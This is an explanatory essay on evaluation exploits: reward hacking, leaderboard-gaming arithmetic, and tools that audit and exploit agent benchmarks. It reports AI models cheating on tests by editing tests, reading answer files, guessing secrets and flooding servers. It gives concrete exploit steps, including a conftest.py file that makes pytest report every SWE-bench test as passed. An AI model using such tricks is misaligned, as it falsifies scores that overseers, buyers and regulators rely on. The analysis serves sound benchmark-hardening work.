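# When to Act on a Described Evaluation Exploit That Nobody Has Demonstrated

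## What an exploit report claims and what can support it

An evaluation exploit is a way to get a high score on a test of an AI system without doing the task that the test exists to measure. People who read an evaluation's code or design sometimes describe an exploit that nobody has yet shown to work. It is a described exploit as long as it exists only in words or mathematics. AI laboratories and benchmark maintainers, the people who keep a benchmark's code, data and leaderboard, must decide whether they should act on the description or can reasonably ask for a demonstration first.

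### How behaviour becomes a score

A benchmark is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring attempts at them. *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* (Kang, 2025) gives the example of booking a flight from San Francisco to Detroit. An AI agent, a model that can use tools over many steps, receives the task and works in an environment of databases and websites. It then submits its result to a grader, which returns success or failure. The score is the share of successes.

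A grader is whatever assigns the score. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sorts graders into code (such as a test suite or a script that compares text), language models that judge against written criteria, and people. Human judgement is the most trusted, but it is slow and expensive, so large benchmarks mostly use code and models. The guide also distinguishes the trace, which is the full record of what the agent did, from the outcome. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

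Developers use the same setup for training. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business of building training tasks, describe the loop: the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer uses the scored attempts to adjust the model so that successful strategies become more likely. No script can score some qualities, such as the tone of a letter, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and use its scores instead. A reward model's mistakes do the same damage as bugs in a script. When an AI system raises its score by means the designers did not intend, this is usually called reward hacking.

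Suppose an agent must read a year of sales records and save a monthly summary in a file called summary.csv. The grader checks that a file with that name exists but doesn't open it. An empty file would therefore pass as a false positive, meaning a wrong solution that the grader accepts.

Real graders have had gaps nearly this wide. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examines τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Some of its airline requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse them. The grader counts an unchanged database as success, so an agent that returns nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o does.

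Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that AI companies promote new models with coding scores and customers use those scores to choose tools. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) adds regulators, operators and journalists to the people who depend on benchmark scores. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), policy decisions increasingly rely on benchmark results to support claims about a model's risk and readiness for deployment.

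How much people rely on a single score is less clear. In *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners and found that a low score could stop a deployment, but a high score did not guarantee one. People in product and policy work often thought benchmarks inadequate for substantive decisions. If scores are mainly used to rule models out, an inflated score does harm by removing a reason to stop. During training, people can't weigh each score against other evidence, because the update uses whatever number the grader returns.

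### Three claims in one report

Someone who reports the summary.csv flaw is usually making three claims: that the flaw exists, so an empty file passes; that an AI system under test would use it; and that scores or training results would change by some stated amount. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

Whether the flaw exists depends only on the evaluation. The reporter may have missed a later script that opens the file and rejects an empty one. An AI system's attempt to cheat doesn't prove that there was a flaw to exploit, either. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, searched its old logs for cheating and found many attempts that could never have worked. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of about 500 real software bugs for agents to fix, five models edited the tests that would judge their work. CAISI explains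 that they gained nothing because the grader restores the tests before running them. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, every model tried at least once to guess the secret answer, and none succeeded.

An agent can exploit a flaw without meaning to. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical benchmark in which agents look for vulnerabilities in programs and the grader checks only for a crash. An agent writes a testing tool that has a bug, the tool crashes, and the agent blames the target program. It gets full credit for a vulnerability that exists only in its own code. Hamin and Edelman, who work at CAISI, define evaluation cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how its makers implemented it, in a way that subverts the measurement. Their definition is broad enough to cover this case.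 CAISI's *Background* argues that the validity of a score depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's.

Whether a system would use a flaw also depends on the system. CAISI cites an experiment with deliberately impossible versions of common benchmarks, in which some leading models cheated in most cases and more capable models generally cheated more. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) relays a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A claim that a system would use a flaw therefore needs to specify the model and date, whereas a flaw in a grader remains until somebody fixes it.

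The size of the effect follows from a little arithmetic. Let *a* be the share of a benchmark's tasks that have the flaw, *s* the share of those tasks that the system solves honestly, and *u* the probability that it uses the exploit on a task it would otherwise fail. Its score then rises by

*a* × (1 − *s*) × *u*.

Suppose 10 tasks in 100 have the summary.csv grader and the system honestly solves six of them. The exploit can then add at most 4 points to its score. If the system saves an empty file on a quarter of the tasks it can't solve, it gains 1 point on average. An agent that only saves empty files scores 10, so "a ten-point flaw" is accurate for that agent but overstates the gain for a system that can solve most of these tasks.

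Measured effects vary just as much. Zhu and colleagues estimated that grading flaws in WebArena, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, cause it to overestimate performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, they found that an agent could overwrite the tests and score 100% without solving anything. The choice of scoring rule can also greatly change the result for a single model. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can handle. A news report by eWeek (2026) gives the estimate as 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. The higher figure is outside the range in which METR trusts its test.

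During training, *u* does not stay fixed. Some common methods compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce the better-scoring ones. If one attempt in eight saves an empty file and another does the work properly, both receive full marks and the update favours both. Training can't reinforce the exploit if no attempt ever finds it. A small initial rate of use can therefore matter far more in training than in a one-off test, and the formula above doesn't capture how fast that rate grows.

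### Five levels of support

Evidence for an exploit comes in five broad kinds. The table sets each against the questions it can help to answer.

| Support | Does the flaw exist? | Would a system use it? | How much would change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An argument | Yes, if the evaluation works as the argument assumes | No evidence | Sometimes a bound |
| A flaw located in the code | Strong evidence, without a test | No evidence | How many tasks are exposed |
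| A proof of concept | Yes | Shows that a system could | How far the exploit can push the score |
| A controlled run in which a system finds the flaw | Yes | Yes, for those models and conditions | A measurement under those conditions |
| Observed exploitation | Yes | Yes, for the model in question | A measurement, if someone counts the cases |

If the grader for summary.csv never reads the file, it will give an empty file the same result as a good one. That logic is sound, and the only doubt is whether the real grader matches the description. A static audit, which searches the evaluation's code, tests and answers before any system runs on it, removes most of that doubt by identifying the faulty line.

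Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to audit ten agent benchmarks and listed 219 distinct flaws in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*. They note that some of these may not be exploitable alone. Open internet access, for example, helps a cheat only if something useful is online. The tool also built ten working exploits, one per benchmark, and aimed each at the highest score it could reach. The difference between 219 flaws and ten exploits should therefore not be counted as 209 false alarms.

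A proof of concept is a working exploit built to show that a flaw is real. Wang and colleagues built ten, and nine reached near-perfect scores without solving any task. Each exploit could use only the information and actions available to a model during the evaluation, so a real system could in principle do the same. The exploits don't show how often a system would choose to do so, because the exploit's author made that choice in advance.

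A controlled run can show whether a system cheats when it has the chance. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts and audited all 1,518 traces. With the baseline prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of tasks without cheating. Many looked up published solutions or read answer files in the test infrastructure.

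Observed exploitation comes from the records of a real evaluation or training run that was not designed to produce it. Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's old logs and found successful cheating in at least 0.3% of Cybench runs and at least 4.8% of runs on an internal version of CVE-Bench. Agents in the CVE-Bench runs were supposed to attack a server through a specified vulnerability, but some flooded it with traffic instead.

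Measured the same way, the Kouremetis result is about 15% of baseline runs. Differences between models may explain part of the gap with CAISI's Cybench figure, since only two of the models CAISI tested, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, succeeded by finding answers online. Detection also matters, because CAISI's search can miss cases and its figures are therefore lower bounds. Finding no exploits in the logs is thus weak evidence that a flaw is harmless, and the absence of reported cases is no evidence if nobody has searched the logs.

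Evidence that looks weaker is still useful when there is strong evidence that a system used an exploit. For example, one trace in which an agent saved an empty summary.csv proves that the exploit works and that a system used it, but someone still has to read the code to learn how many other tasks share the same grader.

### Two errors, and the possible responses

Maintainers who receive a report can err by acting on a false one or ignoring a true one. Acting on a false report wastes time and can leave the evaluation worse than before. For example, if a maintainer responds to the summary.csv report with a strict check on the file's contents, including its column names, correct summaries with other column names will fail. CORE-Bench had a similar problem when its grader rejected "96.12" because it required "96.124991…". Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score there rose from 42% to 95%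 after repairs to several such faults and a switch to a less restrictive setup for the agent.

Ignoring a true report leaves buyers and regulators with inflated scores and lets training reinforce the exploit. It also makes comparisons unfair, because a model that does the task as intended is at a disadvantage against one that uses the exploit. A report can also be right about the flaw but wrong about its size, which can lead readers to react too strongly or too weakly.

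The mildest response is a warning note beside the score. Where developers cannot remove a flaw, Zhu and colleagues ask them to publish evidence of how much it matters. Evaluators can also leave the tasks unchanged and screen the results. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests discarding the affected runs when cheating is rare, and adding an automatic judge that fails those runs when it is common. Clearer rules in the task instructions are easy to add but only partly effective. In Kouremetis's study, the harshest anti-cheating prompt cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under at least one anti-cheating prompt.

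A patch changes the evaluation itself, for example by deleting leaked answers, restoring files before grading or adding hidden tests. Each fix has a drawback. Cutting off the internet stops agents from looking up solutions, but it also takes away documentation that a human expert would consult. When Wang and colleagues patched their ten benchmarks, the original exploits mostly stopped working, but a second round of attacks exposed new ones, and only four patches cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half.

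A patch does not correct scores already published. Rescoring applies a corrected grader to saved responses, and *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) found that this alone changed the measured differences between models. If the flaw affected what the agents did during the run, the evaluator has to run them again. Maintainers can also replace part of a benchmark. METR (2026) removed 15 tasks from its suite and updated 53, generally because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the tasks were easy to reward-hack.

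The last resort is to retire the benchmark, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, 18 months after releasing it. Retirement stops the flaw from affecting new scores, but people can no longer use the benchmark to compare new models with old ones.

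## Mathematical arguments that a score can be gamed

A mathematical argument uses the scoring rules to show what a participant could gain. Some of these arguments apply to almost every imperfect score, so they give a maintainer little information about any particular score. Others show how much a participant could gain on a particular leaderboard.

### When two scores disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They compare a true reward, which measures what the designer wants, with a proxy reward, which the designer actually uses. A policy is the rule by which a system picks its actions. Write *T*(π) for the true reward that policy π earns on average and *P*(π) for its average proxy reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

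*P*(π) > *P*(π′) and *T*(π) < *T*(π′).

Switching from π′ to π then raises the proxy and makes the real outcome worse.

Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy rewards only the attic. A robot that cleans just the attic earns a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 1. A robot that cleans the bedroom and kitchen earns a true reward of 2 and a proxy reward of 0. The proxy ranks the worse robot higher, so this pair of reward functions is hackable.

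Suppose the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen. If the robot must follow a fixed plan, cleaning a given room either always or never, this proxy is unhackable, because no plan has a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than another. If the robot may choose at random whether to clean a room, the proxy is hackable. A robot that always cleans only the attic earns 1 on both measures, while one that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic on nine days out of ten, earns a proxy reward of 0.9 but a true reward of 1.9.

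The main theorem generalises this. When a system may choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable in only two cases: it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward has one direction in which it rises fastest. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. The same is true among policies that already do well on the proxy, because small changes are still possible there. If the system can choose only from a finite list of policies, however, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

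Almost every grader is an imperfect proxy, so a report that only calls a grader hackable in this sense gives its maintainer very little to act on. A report that names the two policies is much more useful, because comparing them shows which check is faulty. In the summary.csv example from the previous section, one agent saves an empty file under the right name and passes, while another saves a correct summary under the wrong name and fails.

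The theorem also does not establish whether training would ever reach the bad policy. A pair of rewards counts as hackable even if they disagree only slightly, or only about behaviour that no system would stumble on. Skalse and colleagues note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, although doing so would earn a low proxy reward and a high true one. They write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking", and cite an earlier experiment with deliberately flawed proxies in which optimisation led to hacking in five of nine settings.

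*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2025) gives a later definition that is closer to what a developer needs to know. It applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the system's present behaviour. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. Suppose the robot now cleans each room on half of all days, for an average true reward of 1.5. If it maximises the attic-only proxy and ignores the other rooms, its true reward falls to 1, so that proxy is hackable. If it maximises the attic-and-bedroom proxy, its true reward rises to 2, so that proxy is not hackable, although both are under the stricter definition. Applying the looser definition requires knowing or estimating what full optimisation would produce.

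### Scoring 60% with random answers

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack whose effect anyone can calculate from a leaderboard's rules. The paper considers contests like those hosted by Kaggle, a company that runs machine-learning competitions. Participants submit predicted answers for a set of test items. Kaggle scores the answers to some of the items immediately and shows the result on a public leaderboard, then uses the rest to decide the final ranking.

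On a leaderboard with *n* yes/no items, a participant who knows nothing about the task submits *k* sheets of random answers and notes each score. The participant then swaps yes and no on every sheet that scored below half. The final submission uses the most common answer to each item across all *k* sheets, including the swapped ones.

A random sheet scores 1/2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√*n*). For 10,000 items that is half a percentage point. Inverting a sheet that scored 49.6% produces one that scores 50.4%, so after this step no sheet is below half. A normally distributed quantity lies on average √(2/π) standard deviations from its mean, and the expected score of a sheet is now

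1/2 + √(2/π) × 1/(2√*n*) = 1/2 + 1/√(2π*n*).

With 10,000 items this is about 50.4%. One such sheet is nearly useless on its own, but the participant has *k* of them, and their errors are independent.

Now consider the votes on a single item. The number of correct votes exceeds *k*/2 by *k*/√(2π*n*) on average, and its standard deviation is about √*k*/2. Dividing the first by the second puts the correct answer ahead by

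*z* = √(2*k*/(π*n*))

standard deviations. When *z* is small, the probability that the correct answer wins the vote is about 1/2 + *z*/√(2π). Substituting for *z* gives the expected score of the final submission:

1/2 + (1/π)√(*k*/*n*).

For *k* = 1,000 and *n* = 10,000, the square root is 0.316 and the gain is 0.10, so the participant scores about 60%. The luckiest of the 1,000 original sheets would score only about 51.6%. A result of 60% is 20 standard deviations above chance, which would count as overwhelming evidence of skill in an ordinary significance test. On 10,000 new items, the same method of voting would score 50%.

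Blum and Hardt's own version discards the sheets that score below half instead of inverting them, which reduces the result to about 57% by the same calculation. Their theorem gives only the order of the gain, √(*k*/*n*), and guarantees it with probability 2/3. It requires the leaderboard to report scores to within 1/√*n*. Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, and rounding that fine would protect only a test with more than ten billion items.

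They also simulated the attack with 12,000 answers, of which 4,000 counted towards the public leaderboard, and the attacker didn't need to know which ones. The public score improved steadily as the attacker made more submissions, while the score on the other 8,000 answers stayed close to half.

Hardt tried a variant on the Heritage Health Prize, a two-year Kaggle contest with a prize pool of $3 million. The contest was over and he did not have the answers, so he scored his submissions against a model of the likely answers. His entry rose from rank 146 to rank 6 on the public leaderboard within about 700 submissions, without his looking at the contest's data. That number of submissions was realistic, since one real team had made 671. The ranks depend on his modelling assumptions, and the public leaderboard did not decide who won the money.

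A maintainer can check every assumption of this attack without running it, so a demonstration would add little. The assumptions concern the number of items, the number of submissions allowed, the precision of the reported scores, and whether the same items decide the final ranking. Blum and Hardt propose a fix called the Ladder mechanism, which shows a participant a new score only if it beats their previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Most random sheets then reveal nothing, and the worst-case error grows with the cube root of log(*k*)/*n* instead of with √(*k*/*n*).

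A participant with several accounts can weaken that protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a bound in which the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends the simpler safeguard of judging contestants only on items for which the leaderboard never reported a score.

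### Why real contests show little of this

People can also inflate a score without meaning to. If researchers keep the changes that raise their score on one test set and drop the others, they gradually fit their models to the chance features of that set. This overfitting should show up as a gap between scores on the reused test and scores on new items.

Kaggle's two rankings make the gap easy to measure. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared them across more than a hundred competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). In each competition, many participants had repeatedly tested their work against the public part of the test, and Kaggle had used the other part only once, at the end. Roelofs and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find little evidence of substantial overfitting. The result held across different kinds of data, models and scoring rules.

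Blum and Hardt had seen the same thing on a smaller scale. They examined a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, with 3,600 public test items, 8,400 private ones and 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams. The top 50 submissions had, if anything, slightly higher errors on the public items, which random differences in difficulty could explain.

Most benchmarks have no private half, so researchers have to build one. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs long used to compare image-recognition models. Models were less accurate on the new photographs, but those that had done better on the old test generally did better on the new one too. If the apparent progress had come from fitting the old photographs, the leading models should have lost much of their advantage.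 A drop across all models more likely means that the new photographs were harder.

The attack's formula partly explains this. The teams in the photo contest made about nine submissions each, and nine random answer sheets would gain less than two percentage points on a test of 3,600 yes/no items. Participants also had no reason to attack a public ranking that paid nothing. Blum and Hardt add that a researcher who acts only on clear improvements over a previous best is in effect following the Ladder mechanism by hand.

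These findings are good evidence that ordinary reuse of a test by people does limited harm. They are weaker evidence about AI systems under heavy optimisation, partly because a training run can grade far more attempts than any contestant would submit. A training grader also gives more detailed feedback, usually returning a result for each task, while a leaderboard returns one number for a whole set of answers. If the items are yes/no, grading one set item by item reveals every correct answer.

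Performance early in training may also be a poor guide. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the proxy and true rewards rose together at first, but then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A developer who stopped checking during the first phase would have concluded that the proxy was safe.

The contest results are also hard to apply to grader bugs, because testing on new items reveals whether a model has overfitted the old ones but not whether both sets share a flaw. An agent that has learned to save an empty summary.csv will pass new tasks as easily as old ones if the same grader marks both. Its public and private scores would agree, but both would be wrong. The studies of Kaggle and ImageNet therefore aren't evidence against a reported grader bug.

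However, heavy optimisation does not necessarily inflate every score. If a developer trains on one set of tasks and tests on another, the training grades do not reveal the test's answers. A strategy can still carry over if the graders for both sets reward it. Experiments would have to establish how often training finds such strategies.

### Publishing the best of many variants

A 2025 dispute about Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for language models, concerned a much simpler statistical argument. Visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model then converts the votes into scores, so that the gap between two AI models' scores predicts how often one beats the other.

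*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) argues that developers can raise their ranking by testing many variants in private and publishing only the best. A score based on a finite number of votes depends partly on luck. Suppose *N* ≥ 2 equally good variants receive independent scores from the same distribution, and let *F*(*x*) be the probability that a score is at most *x*. The probability that all *N* scores are at most *x* is *F*(*x*)ᴺ, which is smaller than *F*(*x*) when *F*(*x*) is strictly between 0 and 1. The best of the *N* scores is therefore more likely to be high than a single score is. Its expected value is higher by the integral of *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*)ᴺ over all *x*, which is positive whenever luck affects the scores.

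A proof can show, without any experiment, that picking the best of several equally good variants raises the expected score. The size of the gain depends on the spread of the scores, which the proof does not determine. If the variation due to luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of two equal variants gains about 6 points on average, the best of ten about 15 and the best of 27 about 20. If the standard deviation is 5 points, these gains halve.

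To find out whether developers did this, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. On the main leaderboard, they attributed ten private variants to Google and 27 to Meta, which released its Llama 4 models shortly afterward. They found none from academic laboratories. Models can misidentify their makers, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they may have misattributed some variants.

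Their evidence on the size of the effect is weaker. The paper gives two incompatible results for the simulated gain from selection. A summary box reports about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text reports about 50 points from twenty. They also submitted two identical copies of their own model Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. These tests show that luck and small changes can move a model several places, but two pairs are too few to estimate the average gain.

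LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that Singh and colleagues chose the simulation's spread arbitrarily and that it had nothing to do with real Arena scores. LMArena estimates that the gain is around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. If all 50 variants were equally good, a gain of 11 points would imply a standard deviation of about 5 points in their scores. Both sides therefore agree that selection biases the score, but they disagree about the size of the bias.

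LMArena also correctly points out that the scores of the two identical copies lie within each other's margins of error. This does not refute the argument about selection, because a developer who can choose between two statistically indistinguishable scores will still publish the higher one.

A stronger objection from LMArena is that when variants really differ, private testing helps a developer find the one that users prefer. That part of the gain is real and will remain however many new votes are collected. The experiment doesn't show whether the 38-point gap between the two versions of the larger Aya model came from luck, a real difference in quality, or both.

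The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues describe an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena answers that in March 2024 it published its rules for testing unreleased models, and that any developer may submit as many variants as capacity allows. It also says it had helped test nine unreleased models from Cohere, where several of its critics work. Equal access would not remove the bias, because developers with more variants to test would still gain more from selection.

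Singh and colleagues separately tested whether training on Arena data could raise a score. They trained three versions of a model that differed only in the share of Arena conversations in their training data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the site, the version without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against a Llama model. The version with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the version with 70% won 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, fell slightly, from 66.5% without Arena data to 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%, so the gain was specific to Arena-style prompts. LMArena objects that a language model judged these comparisons, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters.

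Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish the score of every tested variant and never withdraw it. They also asked for a cap on the number of variants, and suggested three at a time. In its reply, LMArena did not adopt the ban on withdrawing scores. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues kept their findings on private testing, including the experiment with identical copies, in the version they presented at NeurIPS in 2025.

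The effect of that label depends on whether LMArena still counts the old votes. If it pools them with the new ones, an 11-point bias from 3,000 votes would fall only to about 7 points after 2,000 more votes. Scoring the released model on new votes alone would remove the bias immediately, for the same reason that Kaggle's private test items defeat the random-answer attack. The proof is enough to justify that change, since it takes little effort and would work whether the true gain is 11 points or 100.

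## Flaws found by reading the code, and exploits built to prove them

A leaderboard's rules are short enough that anyone can check a mathematical argument about them. An agent benchmark is harder to check because it has hundreds of tasks, each with its own instruction, files and tests, and its flaws are usually in those details. For years people searched for such flaws by hand. In 2026 several research groups used language models instead. Some of the models only read the code, while others also tried to exploit it.

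### Checking the parts of a task against each other

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, a static audit tool that gives a language model four parts of a task at once: the instruction to the agent, the reference solution, the grader and the environment setup. The model works out what the instruction requires, then checks whether the reference solution does that, whether the grader measures it, whether the instruction omits anything essential and whether the task is possible in the environment. It then merges any findings that a single fix would resolve.

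A task's instruction, grader and reference solution can each look right on their own but conflict with one another. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, one instruction asks for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a string of characters. The grader searches that list for the name "Foscarnet", so an agent that follows the instruction fails. Another instruction tells the agent to use a different data file from the one the reference solution opens.

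ScienceAgentBench's creators and nine subject experts had already reviewed it in several rounds, but BenchGuard still found 12 defects that the creators then confirmed. Their confirmation is strong evidence that these defects are real. It doesn't show how many others BenchGuard missed, because the list includes only defects BenchGuard found.

Tu and colleagues compared an audit by language models with independent expert revisions, using 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. The experts had revised 17 of these tasks to address 24 distinct problems. Five models together identified 20 of the 24 exactly, or 83.3%. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 13. The five-model audit cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes. Another language model matched the findings to the problems. People checked every exact match, but the total would have been 19 or 17 with two alternative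 judging models.

The match rate is a poor guide to how well the tool finds exploits, because none of the 24 problems was a grader that accepts wrong answers. Twenty-one were gaps in the instructions and three were errors in the reference solutions. Most defects of these kinds cause correct work to fail, which lowers scores. In Kang's example from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, graders written for outdated versions of websites lowered agents' measured performance by 28 percentage points.

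The effect can also be small. The ScienceAgentBench team released a repaired version after checking problems that BenchGuard had flagged. Of the five before-and-after results that Tu and colleagues list, four rose by 0.3 to 2.0 points. The fifth fell by 1.9 points, which suggests the old version had given that system undeserved credit.

### False alarms and missed exploits

BenchGuard attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each finding. It labels a finding "Confirmed" at 0.8 or above, "Likely" from 0.55 and "Possible" from 0.3, and drops anything lower. The scores are the language model's estimates of its own accuracy. Tu and colleagues warn that they have not calibrated them, so a reader can't assume that about 80 of every 100 findings scored 0.8 are correct. "Confirmed" therefore means only that the model gave the finding a high score. A maintainer who receives such a report will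 learn more from the lines of code it cites than from the score.

The five models produced 383 findings on the 50 BIXBench tasks, and 272 of them did not match any expert revision even partially. Tu and colleagues classed 112 of these as complaints about scoring with no demonstrated harm and 48 as objections to defensible scientific choices. Another 88 asked for information that the agent already had or for clarifications that would not affect the score. The remaining 24 pointed to serious contradictions, but they covered only five tasks because several models had reported the same ones. In one of the five, the grader removes the minus sign from an answer, which could let a number with the wrong sign pass.

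Sorting all of this took less than an hour, so a high rate of false alarms is tolerable for a 50-task benchmark. Someone unfamiliar with the tasks would probably need longer.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger audit, covering 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, uses a language model that can open files and run commands, and costs about $0.60 per task. It reported at least one major problem in 25.7% of tasks, and only minor problems in another 15.1%. The rate of major problems ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment, where graders often have to judge complicated answers.

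To measure false alarms, people reviewed 56 of the major findings, drawn from 12 prominent benchmarks. They judged 73% fully correct, 18% partly correct and 9% wrong. For 30 minor findings, the figures were 63%, 20% and 17%. With so small a sample, the 73% could be off by about 12 points in either direction, and prominent benchmarks may differ from the rest.

The tool did better when it could also read traces of agents attempting the tasks. Reviewers judged 23 of 25 findings from audits with traces on SWE-bench Verified fully correct. Traces also revealed new problems. Across the benchmarks audited both ways, the static audit had flagged on average only 53% of the major problems that the tool flagged with traces.

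Comparing the tool's findings with maintainers' fixes can show what it misses. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had proposed fixes for 21 problems without seeing the audit. The tool matched 14 of them exactly and another three in part. One it missed was in a task called fix-git, where files left over from installation let an agent cheat. This was the only one of the 21 that Wang, Bianchi and colleagues describe as enabling cheating. A single case proves little, but the tool's instructions make such a miss likely. They tell it to check whether a competent developer, reading only the prompt, could reliably produce a passing solution, and to look for tests that accept trivially wrong answers, but they don't tell it to imagine an agent that attacks the grader.

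The static audit flagged major problems in 21 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while a working exploit passes all 500. In SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, the audit flagged 85 of 731 tasks, and an exploit passes all 731. A task can be fair to an honest agent and still give full marks to one that cheats, so a clean audit is evidence against exploits only if the auditor looked for them.

### Building the exploit

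Both of those exploits came from BenchJack, the tool that Wang and colleagues at Berkeley used to audit ten agent benchmarks. The coding agent Claude Code runs the audits in three stages.

In the first stage, reconnaissance, the agent finds the script that starts an evaluation, the scoring functions and the files that hold the answers. It then maps every point where the grader receives something that the evaluated system controls.

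In the second stage, the flaw scan, the agent checks those points for eight kinds of flaw. It can find some of them with simple text searches. For example, Python's eval function runs a piece of text as code, so a grader that applies it to the answer of an agent being tested lets that agent run its own commands. Other flaws, such as a scoring rule that skips a check, require the scanning agent to follow the program's logic. It records each finding with its location, its severity and the tasks it affects.

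In the third stage, the agent tries to build an exploit that scores as high as possible without solving any tasks. The exploit must start the benchmark in the official way, and the benchmark's code can't be modified beforehand. The agent runs the exploit, studies the tasks it failed to break, and revises the exploit. A separate step then checks the exploit against the rules.

SWE-bench Verified illustrates what this adds to reading. The agent submits each bug fix as a patch, a set of changes to the program's files. The exploit works as follows:

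1. The agent's patch adds a file called conftest.py to the program's main folder.
2. The grader applies the patch inside a container, an isolated environment for running software. It restores the test files on its list to their original state, but the new file is not on that list and survives.
3. The grader starts pytest, a standard tool for running Python tests. Pytest automatically loads any conftest.py file that it finds there.
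4. Nine lines in that file make pytest report every test as passed, whatever actually happened.
5. The grader reads the report and marks the bug as fixed.

CAISI had seen models edit the tests on this benchmark and gain nothing, because the grader restores the original tests. A maintainer who knew this could reasonably have doubted a report that agents can tamper with the tests. The exploit shows that restoring the test files protects those files but not the program that runs them. A demonstration is most informative in cases like this, where a safeguard exists and people disagree about what it covers.

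In other cases, reading the code is almost enough to prove the flaw. Anyone who reads the code for FrontierSWE, a set of 17 long programming tasks, can see that it takes its scores from a file in a folder that the agent can write to. The exploit puts a maximum score in that file in advance, then replaces the program that would have overwritten it, a step that took some ingenuity to devise.

BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores on every benchmark except AgentBench, which combines several kinds of task. AgentBench's grader for database questions applies eval to some answers, so a single answer can overwrite the comparison function so that it always returns "true". Every later database answer then passes. The other kinds of task don't use that code, so the exploit passed 300 of the 903 tasks.

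The result of such an attempt also depends on the attacker. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reported in April that a Berkeley exploit agent had scored 73% on OSWorld without solving any tasks. BenchJack's exploit passed all 369 OSWorld tasks. The higher score probably reflects a better exploit rather than a worse grader. A first attempt that fails or only partly works is therefore weak evidence that the grader is sound.

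### Why many flaws barely move a score

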